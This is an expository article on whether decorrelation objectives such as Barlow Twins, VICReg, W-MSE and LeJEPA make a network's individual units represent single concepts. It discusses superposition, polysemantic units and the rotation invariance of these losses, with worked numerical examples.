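# Do self-supervised redundancy objectives shape what concepts a network represents?

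## Redundancy, features and superposition

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns from relations within the data, such as the fact that two different crops of a photograph show the same thing. Some self-supervised methods, including Barlow Twins and VICReg, use a redundancy objective, a loss that penalises correlation between the network's output units. A unit is one coordinate of the output, such as the 17th number in a list of 2,048 that the network produces from an image. Researchers introduced the penalty to keep the outputs informative. It is a separate question whether the penalty also changes which concepts a network represents and how the network arranges them. A concept here is a property of the input that people can recognise and name, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

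Redundancy objectives can be expected to shape what a network represents. If two units always rise and fall together, one of them is redundant, and penalising this makes each unit carry information that the others lack. Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021) describe the loss in *Barlow Twins* similarly, saying that decorrelating the output units makes them hold non-redundant information about the image. Images vary in fairly separate ways, such as which animal they show, what colour it is, and whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. One might therefore guess that each unit would represent one of these, and that a person could then interpret the network one unit at a time.

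The idea that reducing redundancy could lead units to represent distinct concepts predates current self-supervised methods. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization*, a 1992 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, gave each unit an adversary, a small predictor that estimated the unit's value from all the other units. Each unit learned to be as unpredictable as possible while still responding to the input. Schmidhuber expected this to make each unit extract "abstract concepts" from the input that were statistically independent of those extracted by the other units.

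### Two views, two networks and the danger of collapse

Barlow Twins trains a network on unlabelled images. It makes two views of each image by randomly cropping it twice, each time perhaps also flipping, recolouring or blurring it. The same network is trained to give similar outputs for both views.

If that reward is the only objective, a network can maximize it by outputting the same vector for every image. The output then contains no information about the image, a failure researchers call collapse. *VICReg* (Bardes, Ponce and LeCun, 2021) distinguishes this from informational collapse, in which the units vary from image to image but vary together, as they would if thousands of units all tracked overall brightness. The correlation penalty targets informational collapse.

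The network has two parts. The encoder produces the representation, and the projector, a second network on top of it, turns the representation into the embedding. In Barlow Twins the encoder has 2,048 output units and the projector has three layers of 8,192 units each. The loss is computed only from the embedding, but after training people keep the encoder and discard the projector. The penalty therefore affects the representation they use only indirectly, which makes the hopeful guess less secure.

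### Barlow's principle

Barlow Twins is named after the neuroscientist Horace Barlow. In *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, Barlow (1961) proposed that the relays along a sensory pathway recode incoming messages to reduce their redundancy while losing little information. He used redundancy in the information-theoretic sense, meaning the share of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. If a channel can carry C bits per second, and messages lasting T seconds carry H bits on average, the redundancy is 1 − H/(CT).

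Barlow gave a small example in which two nerve fibres, A and B, enter a relay and two others, X and Y, leave it. In any short interval, each fibre either fires or stays silent. To use as few impulses as possible, the relay represents the most common input by silence and the rarest by firing both X and Y. Suppose that A and B both fire seldom, and that B hardly ever fires without A. The most common input is then silence, and the rarest is B alone. The other two inputs each get a single impulse, for example X for A alone and Y for A and B together. X then fires when exactly one of A and B fires, so it detects disagreement between them, while Y copies B.

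From cases like this, Barlow concluded that removing redundancy would almost inevitably lead to a single impulse standing for a complex feature of the input that allows a concise description of the scene. This is a clear statement of the optimistic view, but the example also gives a reason for caution. "A and B disagree" is a good property, but few people listing the input's properties in advance would have thought of it. The procedure arrived at it from the statistics of the input, and does not favour properties that people already have names for.

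Zbontar and colleagues describe Barlow's goal as a factorial code, a code with statistically independent components. Barlow's 1961 chapter does not use the term; Schmidhuber's paper cites *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes* by Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) for it. In a factorial code, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its code symbols, P(u₁, …, uₙ) = P(u₁) × … × P(uₙ), so knowing some symbols does not help predict the others.

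Modern redundancy objectives enforce a weaker condition. They push the linear correlation between pairs of units towards zero, but two units can have zero correlation even when one fully determines the other. For example, if one unit outputs x, distributed symmetrically around zero, and another outputs x², their correlation is zero even though x determines x². Zbontar and colleagues present their loss as a proxy for entropy under a Gaussian model of the embeddings. Uncorrelated variables are independent if their joint distribution is Gaussian, but real embeddings are not guaranteed to have such a distribution.

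Even the full factorial code might not give each concept its own unit. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) judged that his original hypothesis had put too much weight on compression. According to the paper, a redundancy-reducing code typically produces a distributed representation, in which many neurons are active at once and generally none is active only for one input of interest. Such a code is compact, since 20 on-off neurons can represent about a million different inputs (2²⁰ ≈ 1,000,000). But an animal needs to count how often things happen in order to learn, and overlapping activity makes those counts less reliable. In a simple model by Barlow and Tony Gardner-Medwin, counting a million inputs reliably takes about a million elements.

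Barlow therefore came to favour elements that are rarely active as well as independent of one another. If he is right, reducing redundancy alone tends to spread concepts across units, and a further pressure towards sparse activity is needed to concentrate each concept in fewer units.

### Features, polysemantic units and superposition

Papers on self-supervised learning often use "feature" to mean a unit. In interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside trained networks, a feature is a direction in activation space that encodes one property of the input. The axes of activation space are the units of a layer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard example from word vectors, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". Gender corresponds to a direction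 in that space, and this direction doesn't have to align with any single coordinate. The activation vector is a sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where wᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present.

Sometimes a feature direction coincides with a unit. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found units in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves at one orientation. They also found units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other, which seem to help locate the edges of objects. Nobody had a name for that property beforehand, so a search that started from a list of known concepts would have missed it.

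A unit that responds to one concept is monosemantic, and a unit that responds to several unrelated ones is polysemantic. The standard example, also from Olah and colleagues, is an InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked for a subtle shared property and found that the unit responds to whiskers and to shiny bonnets separately. Polysemantic units make a network hard to follow because the possible connections between meanings multiply. When a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

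One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, in which a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. For example, a single unit could signal "dog" with positive values and "car" with negative ones. This works well as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. When both appear, the values partly cancel and each feature distorts the reading of the other, an error called interference. Sparse features, which are absent from most inputs, rarely occur together, so a network can accept some interference in order to represent more features. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this tradeoff in small toy networks.

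Superposition makes units polysemantic because the layer has more features than units, but units can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, "dog" and "red", in perpendicular directions. If the directions lie along the axes, each unit has one meaning. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes the first unit output (dog + red)/√2 and the second (dog − red)/√2, so both units are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the features remain perpendicular and don't outnumber the dimensions. Adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 recovers "dog" exactly. For this reason, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines superposition by the feature directions, not by the behaviour of single units.

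Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, applied the same rotation to a real network. They took a layer of 256 units from AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on photographs of places. For each unit, they marked the image regions that produced its top 0.5% of activations and compared these with regions that people had labelled for nearly 1,200 concepts. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap (the shared area divided by the combined area) exceeded 0.04. Then they applied a random rotation to the layer. The rotated layer held the same information, since the next layer could undo the rotation, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

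The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged. The drop also offers some encouragement for the optimistic guess, because it shows that ordinary training had placed far more concepts on the axes than chance would, so training can influence how well concepts align with units. Elhage and colleagues point to activation functions as one cause. A function such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero one unit at a time, treats the axes differently from all other directions and so encourages features to line up with them. They call such axes a privileged basis. It is far from obvious whether a correlation penalty also encourages this alignment.

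Polysemantic units can also have causes other than superposition and rotation. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that they can arise incidentally, by chance during training, even in networks with enough capacity to give every feature its own unit.

### Three questions and the tools for each

The opening question therefore divides into three:

1. Which concepts does the network represent at all?
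2. Do those concepts line up with single units?
3. Does the network pack in more features than it has dimensions?

Researchers usually test which concepts a network represents with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the network's frozen activations. Zbontar and colleagues trained one on the Barlow Twins representation to recognise the thousand object classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection. It classified 73.2% of images correctly, against 76.5% for the same architecture trained with labels, so the representation clearly contains information about object class. But the probe can combine all 2,048 units, so its score doesn't show whether concepts align with individual units. A linear probe can also miss features in superposition. Shi and colleagues note that when two sparse features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance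 unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer.

Measuring alignment requires tests on individual units, like the one Bau and colleagues devised. These tests depend on the researchers' list of concepts, so a unit that detects something not on the list is scored as uninterpretable.

Counting features is the hardest of the three, because nobody knows a trained network's features in advance. Most researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second model trained afterwards to rewrite the network's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies this method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, treating its dense activation vectors as sparse combinations of unknown feature vectors. The activations for a picture of a red car might be rewritten as "car", "red" and "street", with every other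 dictionary entry at zero. The basic autoencoder turns activations x into a longer code z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), rebuilds them as x′ = W_dec z, and is trained to minimise ‖x − x′‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity in z, so that most of its entries stay at zero.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use such a dictionary to measure superposition. They compute each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, take the entropy H(p) of those shares, and define the number of effective features as F = e^H(p). Dividing F by the number of units N gives their measure, ψ = F/N. Any value above 1 indicates superposition. For example, a layer of 100 units whose activity is spread evenly over 200 features has ψ = 2. The accuracy of ψ depends on the quality of the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues cite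 an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

Using this measure, Bereska and colleagues found that dropout lowers superposition. Earlier work had linked dropout to more polysemantic units, so the answers about alignment and packing differ in this case. Dropout silences random units at each training step, which encourages a network to keep backup copies of a feature on several units. Superposition probably falls because these copies use up room. A redundancy objective penalises copying, at least in the embedding, so it might be expected to make fewer units polysemantic but leave room for more features and so for more superposition, which someone hoping for one concept per unit would not want.

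## How Barlow Twins and VICReg work

How strongly a redundancy objective discourages copies depends on what exactly it measures. Barlow Twins measures correlations over one batch of images at a time. In the main experiments of Zbontar and colleagues, a batch held 2,048 images and a training step ran as follows:

1. Make two views of every image, which gives a batch A and a batch B.
2. Pass both batches through the encoder and the projector. Each batch becomes a table with one row per image and one column for each of the embedding's 8,192 units.
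3. In every column, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, so that each unit has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the batch.
4. For every pair of units i and j, multiply unit i's value for view A by unit j's value for view B, and average over the images. The result, Cᵢⱼ, is a correlation between −1 and 1. Together these numbers form the cross-correlation matrix C.
5. Compute the loss from C, and adjust the weights of the encoder and projector to lower it.

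The loss is

L = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cᵢⱼ²

A diagonal entry Cᵢᵢ compares a unit with itself across the two views. It equals 1 when the unit gives the same standardised value to both views of every image, so the first sum, the invariance term, is lowest when cropping and recolouring don't change these values. The second sum, the redundancy term, uses the off-diagonal entries, which compare different units, and is zero when no two units correlate. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Zbontar and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.005.

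In an embedding with only two units, C might have 0.9 and 0.8 on the diagonal and 0.6 in both off-diagonal entries. The invariance term is then 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and the redundancy term is 0.005 × (0.36 + 0.36) = 0.0036. The redundancy term is less than a tenth of the loss, even though a correlation of 0.6 means the units share a lot of information.

That changes with the size of the embedding, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. With 8,192 units, C has 8,192 diagonal entries and about 67 million off-diagonal ones. If every off-diagonal entry were 0.6, the redundancy term would be about 121,000, while the invariance term stays below 8,192 as long as every unit correlates positively with itself across views. The small λ offsets the large number of pairs.

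The loss can't reach zero at this size. Each unit's values over the batch form a list of 2,048 numbers, and at most 2,048 such lists can be mutually uncorrelated, so some of the 8,192 units must be correlated and C cannot equal the identity matrix. *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) derives a lower bound on this correlation. If the two views agree perfectly, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to at least 8,192²/2,048 − 8,192 = 24,576, which is a typical correlation of 0.019 over 67 million entries. This is no larger than the sampling noise, since fully independent units would show correlations of about 0.022 by chance in a batch of 2,048.

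### VICReg's three terms

Barlow Twins relies on its normalisation step to keep units from going constant, since a unit that never varies has no correlation with anything, itself included. VICReg drops the normalisation and replaces it with an explicit term. With Z and Z′ as the embeddings of the two batches of views, the loss of Bardes and colleagues is

L = 25 s(Z, Z′) + 25 [v(Z) + v(Z′)] + [c(Z) + c(Z′)]

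- The invariance term s is the mean squared distance between the embeddings of an image's two views. It keeps the network from encoding whatever differs between the views.
- The variance term is v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zʲ) + ε)), where d is the number of units, zʲ holds the values of unit j over the batch and ε is a tiny constant. It costs nothing once a unit's standard deviation reaches 1. Below that it pushes the unit to vary more, which prevents the collapse to a single output vector.
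- The covariance term c(Z) = (1/d) Σᵢ≠ⱼ [Cov(Z)ᵢⱼ]² plays the part of the redundancy term. It prevents informational collapse.

Without the square root in the variance term, the hinge would act on the variance itself, and its gradient would shrink to zero as a unit's output approached a constant. Training could then no longer pull the unit back. The covariance term can't prevent this collapse, because a network that outputs the same vector for every image has zero covariance between all its units, which minimizes the term.

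*A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) notes that VICReg's variance term is closely related to the diagonal part of the Barlow Twins loss but has a different purpose. VICReg raises the diagonal to keep the units varying, while Barlow Twins does so to make the views agree.

VICReg also computes its covariances within each batch of views, whereas Barlow Twins computes correlations between the two batches. This makes little difference for two views of a photograph. In preliminary tests, Zbontar and colleagues found that a within-batch version of their own loss did about as well. The difference matters when two different networks process the two inputs, such as a photograph and its caption, because their outputs can have quite different statistics. Even when both inputs were photographs, giving each branch its own weights lowered accuracy by 4.5 points for Barlow Twins but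 only 2.1 for VICReg in tests by Bardes and colleagues.

### What the correlation penalty adds

Both groups removed terms from their losses and trained again. They then scored each network with a linear probe on ImageNet.

| Terms in the loss | Barlow Twins (300 epochs) | VICReg (100 epochs) |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| No correlation penalty | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| No invariance term | 0.1% | collapse |

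These 2021 accuracies are long out of date, but the differences between them are still informative. The two columns differ in training length, measured in epochs (passes through the training images), so the useful comparisons are between rows in the same column.

Without the invariance term, Barlow Twins did no better than chance at classifying images into a thousand classes. The remaining loss doesn't require units to encode the content that the two views share, so any set of uncorrelated functions of the pixels can satisfy it, even if those functions are useless.

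The middle row bears most directly on concepts. Here the network only has to make each unit vary and keep it consistent across views, and the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other despite enforcing this differently. Adding the correlation penalty then gained 14 points for Barlow Twins and 11 for VICReg. So the penalty does change what the representation contains, at least for object classes, by adding information that a linear classifier can use. But because the gain is in a probe score, it doesn't show whether single units became any cleaner.

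The gain also depends on the agreement and variance terms being strong enough. When Bardes and colleagues gave all three VICReg terms a weight of 1, training collapsed. When they raised the agreement and variance weights to 5, accuracy reached 68.1%, and raising them further changed little. Barlow Twins was not very sensitive to λ, but it depended on its normalisation. When Zbontar and colleagues removed batch normalisation from the projector's hidden layers, accuracy barely fell (71.2%). When they also stopped standardising the units before computing C, it fell to 53.4%, lower than the score without any redundancy penalty.

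### Whitening as a hard constraint

A penalty leaves some correlation in place if removing it would cost too much elsewhere in the loss. Ermolov, Siarohin and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, took the stricter route of removing all of it. Their method, W-MSE, takes the projector's outputs v for a batch, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and computes

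z = W(v − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

This operation is called whitening. Afterwards, every unit has variance 1 and every pair of units has covariance exactly 0 over the batch, whatever the network outputs. The loss has only one term, the squared distance between the whitened embeddings of two views after both are scaled to length 1. Collapse is impossible because the whitened embeddings always spread out in all directions. As training pulls the embeddings of one image's views together, the embeddings of other images have to move to keep the covariance fixed.

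Zero covariance between units doesn't guarantee that they represent different concepts. It constrains only pairs of units, averaged over a batch, and very many arrangements of concepts satisfy it, including ones in which every unit responds a little to every concept. Ermolov and colleagues write that the constraint encourages the units to represent "different semantic content". This is the optimistic guess about redundancy, and it would be most likely to hold in a whitened embedding, where no correlation remains.

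Whitening also has practical drawbacks, because the covariance matrix must be estimated from the batch, and the estimate is unstable unless the batch is much larger than the embedding. Ermolov and colleagues therefore split each batch into sub-batches with twice as many samples as the embedding has units, and whiten each one separately. The 8,192-unit embedding of Barlow Twins would need sub-batches of 16,384 samples. W-MSE uses a much narrower embedding, and Zbontar and colleagues list it at 66.3% on the ImageNet probe, against 73.2% for Barlow Twins, which uses soft decorrelation. The two methods also differ in embedding width and training recipe, so the gap is weak evidence that soft decorrelation is better in itself.

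### Decorrelating units or pushing images apart

Before Barlow Twins, the usual way to prevent collapse was contrastive learning. A contrastive method such as SimCLR also pulls the views of one image together, but it prevents collapse by pushing the embeddings of different images apart. Zbontar and colleagues stress two differences: Barlow Twins works with batches of 256, where SimCLR loses about 4 points of accuracy, and it benefits from very wide embeddings.

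Garrido and colleagues show that the two ideas are algebraically close. Write the embeddings of a batch as a table K with M rows, one per unit, and N columns, one per image. The redundancy criterion L_nc adds up the squared inner products between different rows. The contrastive criterion L_c adds up the squared inner products between different columns. For any table of numbers at all,

L_nc + Σ (row length)⁴ = L_c + Σ (column length)⁴

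Suppose there are two units and three images. The first unit outputs 1, 1, 0 and the second outputs 0, 1, 1, and these outputs form the rows of a table. The rows have an inner product of 1, whose square counts once in each order, so L_nc = 2. Both rows have squared length 2, and squaring these values adds 4 + 4, for a total of 10. The columns of the table are the image embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The middle one has inner product 1 with each of the others, which have inner product 0 with each other, so L_c = 4. The squared lengths are 1, 2 and 1, and their squares add 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, for the same total of 10.

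The left side is the sum of the squared entries of KKᵀ, which contains every inner product between units. The right side is the same sum for KᵀK, which contains every inner product between images. These two sums are always equal, so the equation holds.

So if all rows have one fixed length and all columns have another, the two criteria differ only by a constant, and lowering one lowers the other by the same amount. Real methods fix only one of these lengths. Barlow Twins standardises its units (the rows), VICReg does roughly the same through its variance term, and SimCLR scales each image's embedding (the columns) to length 1. Garrido and colleagues derive bounds on how much the criteria can then differ. The bounds are wide, but in the practical cases they measured, the sum of lengths stayed within a single-digit factor of the favourable end of the bounds.

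Garrido and colleagues also checked whether the remaining difference affects accuracy. Bardes and colleagues had measured 64.4% for SimCLR and 68.6% for VICReg after 100 epochs. With careful tuning, Garrido's group raised SimCLR to 68.6% as well. SimCLR's loss isn't exactly L_c, because it rewards embeddings for pointing in opposite directions, not just for being perpendicular. A variant that uses absolute similarities, and so fits the theorem better, scored 68.7%.

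Results from BYOL and SimSiam also hint that decorrelation can arise without a loss term that targets it. Both methods train one branch to predict the other's output, and neither kind of penalty appears in their losses. Bardes and colleagues measured the average correlation between units in the representations of several methods. The correlations were far lower in BYOL and SimSiam than in VICReg trained without its covariance term.

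This limits how distinctive a redundancy objective's effect on concepts can be. If a Barlow Twins network has unusually clean units, comparing it with a network trained on labels won't show that the correlation penalty is the cause. The right comparison is with a contrastive network trained on the same views with the same projector. The theorem makes a large difference between those two networks less likely, but it doesn't settle the result, because it concerns the value of the loss and not the path that training takes. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to optimisation and implementation details.

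### From decorrelation to a Gaussian target

Decorrelation, whether soft or hard, is a weaker condition than independence. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, set a stricter target by training the embeddings to follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, a round cloud of points in which every unit has mean 0 and variance 1. An embedding that met this target would have independent units and so be a factorial code.

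They prove that if the embeddings spread further in some directions than in others, a regularised linear probe will learn at least one task with more bias than it would from an evenly spread embedding. Someone who doesn't know what the network will be used for should therefore avoid favouring any direction. This reason for spreading embeddings evenly is unrelated to interpretability.

Comparing a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions with a Gaussian is hard to do directly. SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), the new term in the LeJEPA loss, uses a theorem by Cramér and Wold: two distributions are identical if and only if they look identical when projected onto every possible line. At each training step SIGReg draws a set of random directions, 1,024 by recommendation. For each direction a, it projects the N embeddings of the batch onto a, which leaves one number aᵀz per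 image, and tests whether these numbers look like draws from a standard normal distribution. The test, due to Epps and Pulley, is

EP(a) = N ∫ |φ̂(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt

φ̂(t) is the average of e^(i t aᵀz) over the batch, known as the empirical characteristic function. For a standard normal distribution it would be e^(−t²/2). The weight w(t) keeps the integral finite, and in practice 17 values of t between −5 and 5 are enough to estimate it. SIGReg is the average of EP(a) over the directions. The full loss combines it with an agreement term, with recommended weights of 0.05 for SIGReg and 0.95 for agreement. Each step draws new directions, so training covers more of them over time. Balestriero and LeCun found that as few as 16 new directions per step worked better than thousands of fixed ones.

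One of Balestriero and LeCun's test cases shows what SIGReg adds to a correlation penalty. The first unit follows a standard normal distribution, and the second equals the first or its negative with equal probability, so a plot of one against the other forms an X. Each unit is Gaussian on its own and their correlation is zero, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms apply no penalty, even though the first unit determines the absolute value of the second. When the points are projected onto a diagonal, half of them land exactly on zero, and the Epps–Pulley test detects the spike. Balestriero and LeCun placed such an X in two coordinates of a 1,024-dimensional Gaussian sample, and SIGReg removed it with ten random directions per step.

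LeJEPA reduces to VICReg if its test checks only that each projection has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and if it uses enough directions. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) builds on VICReg by adjusting the lengths of the embeddings to bring their distribution closer to a Gaussian.

The reported results are good. A large vision transformer (ViT-H/14) trained with LeJEPA reached 79% on the ImageNet probe, and about 50 smaller architectures from eight families all trained successfully on a ten-class subset with little tuning. On Galaxy10, a set of 11,000 galaxy photographs, networks trained from scratch with LeJEPA beat DINOv2 and DINOv3, which came from much larger efforts and were trained on everyday images. The 79% is not directly comparable with Barlow Twins' 73.2%, because Barlow Twins used an older and smaller encoder. A Gaussian target also doesn't seem necessary for a high score. *LeJEPA Features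 Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) lists iBOT, a teacher-student method without one, at 79.8% with a considerably smaller transformer.

The title of that paper gives its two objections. The first is that SIGReg doesn't reach its target. Das and Chaudhari took batches of 256 embeddings with 64 units, confined them to a 48-dimensional subspace and used gradient descent to minimise SIGReg. The test accepted every such batch as an isotropic Gaussian. With only 32 dimensions in use, it still accepted 90%. Adding directions didn't help. When some dimensions are missing, the variance of a projection differs slightly from one direction to the next, and 256 samples are too few to distinguish that difference from noise. With 1,024 samples, the test did detect the 48-dimensional case. These are worst cases found by an optimiser, but training also uses an optimiser to minimise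 SIGReg. In real LeJEPA training runs, Das and Chaudhari found that the effective number of dimensions stayed far below the nominal one.

The second objection is that the agreement term conflicts with a Gaussian distribution of embeddings. When an image's views have embeddings that point in different directions, the penalty for disagreement grows with the square of the embeddings' length, so minimising it gives ambiguous images short embeddings. Length then depends on direction, while in an isotropic Gaussian the two are independent. Das and Chaudhari tested whether this matters on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. SIGReg scored 78.9%. A regulariser that enforced the right lengths, evenly spread directions and independence between length and direction scored 80.0%. Dropping the independence requirement raised the score to 81.0%. PolarReg, the final version of this looser regulariser, also beat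 LeJEPA on the full ImageNet, by 3.4 points with a mid-sized transformer after 100 epochs.

So LeJEPA's embeddings are not a factorial code in practice, and pushing them closer to one did not give the best probe score. A more independent embedding might still have cleaner units, since none of these scores depends on individual units.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, rank the methods by how fully each one enforces a Gaussian distribution. InfoNCE, the loss behind SimCLR, enforces it only implicitly, VICReg enforces only its variances and covariances, and LeJEPA enforces all of it. They also show that if the data come from independent Gaussian factors, and each factor drifts a little at random between views, a perfectly trained LeJEPA recovers all of the factors, but only up to a rotation, so a single unit can still mix many of them.

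## Why uncorrelated units can still mix concepts

The rotation that Klindt and colleagues could not rule out for LeJEPA is just as much a problem for Barlow Twins. Suppose training has succeeded completely, so that the cross-correlation matrix C is the identity and both views of every image have the same standardised embedding. Write z_A and z_B for the standardised embeddings of the two views, as columns with one entry per unit. C is the average of z_A z_Bᵀ over the images. Now multiply every embedding by the same rotation matrix Q, for which QQᵀ = I. The new cross-correlation matrix is

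average of (Qz_A)(Qz_B)ᵀ = QCQᵀ = QIQᵀ = QQᵀ = I

So the loss is still zero after the rotation. The two views agree, so the covariance matrix within each view is also the identity, and the rotated units already have a standard deviation of 1. Barlow Twins standardises each unit before computing C, which therefore changes nothing here. The network can produce the rotated embedding because the projector's last layer is linear and can absorb Q into its weights.

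Every network with zero loss therefore has infinitely many equivalents, also with zero loss, whose units are different mixtures of its own. If one of these networks has a single concept in each unit, almost all the others don't. The same holds for W-MSE, because if W satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, so does QW for any rotation Q. It also holds for LeJEPA, because rotation leaves an isotropic Gaussian unchanged.

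Which of these solutions does training reach? Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a simplified Barlow Twins exactly for a linear network, whose embedding is Wx for an input x. Starting from suitable weights, the solution at time t is

W(t) = U S(t) V

The rows of V are the input directions that vary most while staying consistent between views. S(t) is a diagonal matrix that scales them, and U is a rotation that distributes them over the units. Only S(t) changes during training. When the starting weights are small, its entries grow to their final values one after another, so the network learns one direction at a time. U keeps its initial value, so each newly learned direction generally appears in many units at once, in proportions set by the starting weights. Simon and colleagues saw the same stepwise growth in deep networks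 trained with Barlow Twins, VICReg and SimCLR.

### When the loss does favour some axes

Simon and colleagues made the loss solvable by giving the invariance and redundancy terms equal weight (λ = 1) and removing the standardisation. The loss is then the sum of all squared entries of C − I, and rotating the axes doesn't change it, whatever C is. The real Barlow Twins loss uses λ = 0.005 and doesn't reach zero in practice, so the choice of axes can matter.

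The loss can be lower when units mix properties than when each unit encodes one. Suppose a network encodes two independent properties, one with a correlation of 1 across views and the other, which cropping and recolouring disturb, with a correlation of 0.6. With one property per unit, the cross-correlation matrix C has 1 and 0.6 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the loss is 0.4² = 0.16. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both units mix the two properties. Both diagonal entries are then 0.8 and both off-diagonal entries are 0.2, so the loss falls by about half, to 2 × 0.2² + 0.005 × 2 × 0.2² = 0.0804.

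The objective can favor mixing because a rotation keeps the sum of the diagonal entries fixed, and the sum of their squared shortfalls from 1 is smallest when every unit has the same shortfall. The redundancy term penalizes mixing, but with only a two-hundredth of the weight. If the units are uncorrelated within each view, any λ below 1 favors mixing. This calculation compares only rotations of one solution, whereas a real network can also change which properties it encodes.

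Rotating the embedding doesn't change VICReg's agreement term, because that term is a distance. The covariance term can favour some axes when the embedding varies more in some directions than in others. These are the principal axes found by principal component analysis, and they needn't match any concept. Rotation doesn't change LeJEPA's loss, whatever its value, provided the method draws its test directions evenly.

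The rotation argument doesn't show that the encoder's units, which are the ones people actually use, must mix concepts. The Barlow Twins representation comes out of a ReLU layer followed by averaging, so its units are never negative, and many rotations would require negative values. The ReLU layers inside the encoder also favour their own axes, for the reason Elhage and colleagues gave. Still, the argument does show that decorrelating the embedding gives little reason to expect each encoder unit to represent a single concept. If the units do, the architecture may be the cause.

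### Two concepts in two units

The 45-degree rotation that mixed "dog" with "red" can also leave the units uncorrelated. Let a be +1 if a photograph contains a dog and −1 if it doesn't, and let b be +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Assume that a and b are independent and that both values are equally common. The network stores them in two units, u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2:

| Photograph | a | b | u | v |
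|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog indoors | +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| Dog outdoors | +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| No dog, indoors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| No dog, outdoors | −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Both units have mean 0 and variance 1. In every row one of them is zero, so their product is always zero and so is their correlation. Each unit depends on both concepts, but if the values are the same for both views, this code has zero Barlow Twins loss, just like a code with *a* in one unit and *b* in the other.

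The units are also far from independent. The squares u² and v² always add up to 2, so when one is 2 the other is 0, and the correlation between the squares is −1. This code is redundant in the information-theoretic sense that Barlow used. Each unit is 0 half the time, √2 a quarter of the time and −√2 a quarter of the time, which gives it 1.5 bits. Together the units carry only the original 2 bits, 1 from each concept, so one bit is duplicated.

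A covariance penalty misses this kind of duplication. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (Arnez and Gomez-Villa, 2026) treats VICReg's variance and covariance terms as an estimate of the embedding's entropy. Apart from sampling error, this estimate is exact only when the embedding is Gaussian and its dimensions are uncorrelated. Otherwise it is too high, so training can raise the estimate without raising the entropy.

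### Decorrelation, independence and sparsity

Papers on redundancy sometimes slide between four conditions that have different consequences. For units z₁, …, zₙ they are:

- Decorrelation: the correlation between zᵢ and zⱼ is zero for every pair.
- Pairwise independence: P(zᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zᵢ)P(zⱼ) for every pair, so knowing one unit changes nothing about the probabilities of another.
- Mutual independence: even knowing all the other units changes nothing about the probabilities of one unit. This is the condition for Barlow's factorial code.
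- Sparsity: each unit is zero for most inputs. This is a condition on each unit by itself, and the other three neither imply it nor follow from it.

Three units can be pairwise independent without being mutually independent. For example, a third unit, ab, could be +1 when a and b agree and −1 when they don't. Any two of the three units are then independent, but multiplying two of them always gives the third.

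| | a and b | u and v | a, b and ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decorrelated | yes | yes | yes |
| Pairwise independent | yes | no | yes |
| Mutually independent | yes | no | no |
| Share of zero values | none | half | none |

The clean code (a, b) and the mixed code (u, v) are both uncorrelated, but only the clean code is pairwise independent. Under certain conditions, a covariance penalty applied to a projector's output can enforce pairwise independence in the representation, which would rule out the mixed code.

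Independence helps here only because a and b aren't Gaussian. If they were independent standard Gaussian variables, u and v would be too, and no test on the distribution of the units could reveal the mixing. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) notes that factors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, would break this symmetry between the factors and their mixtures.

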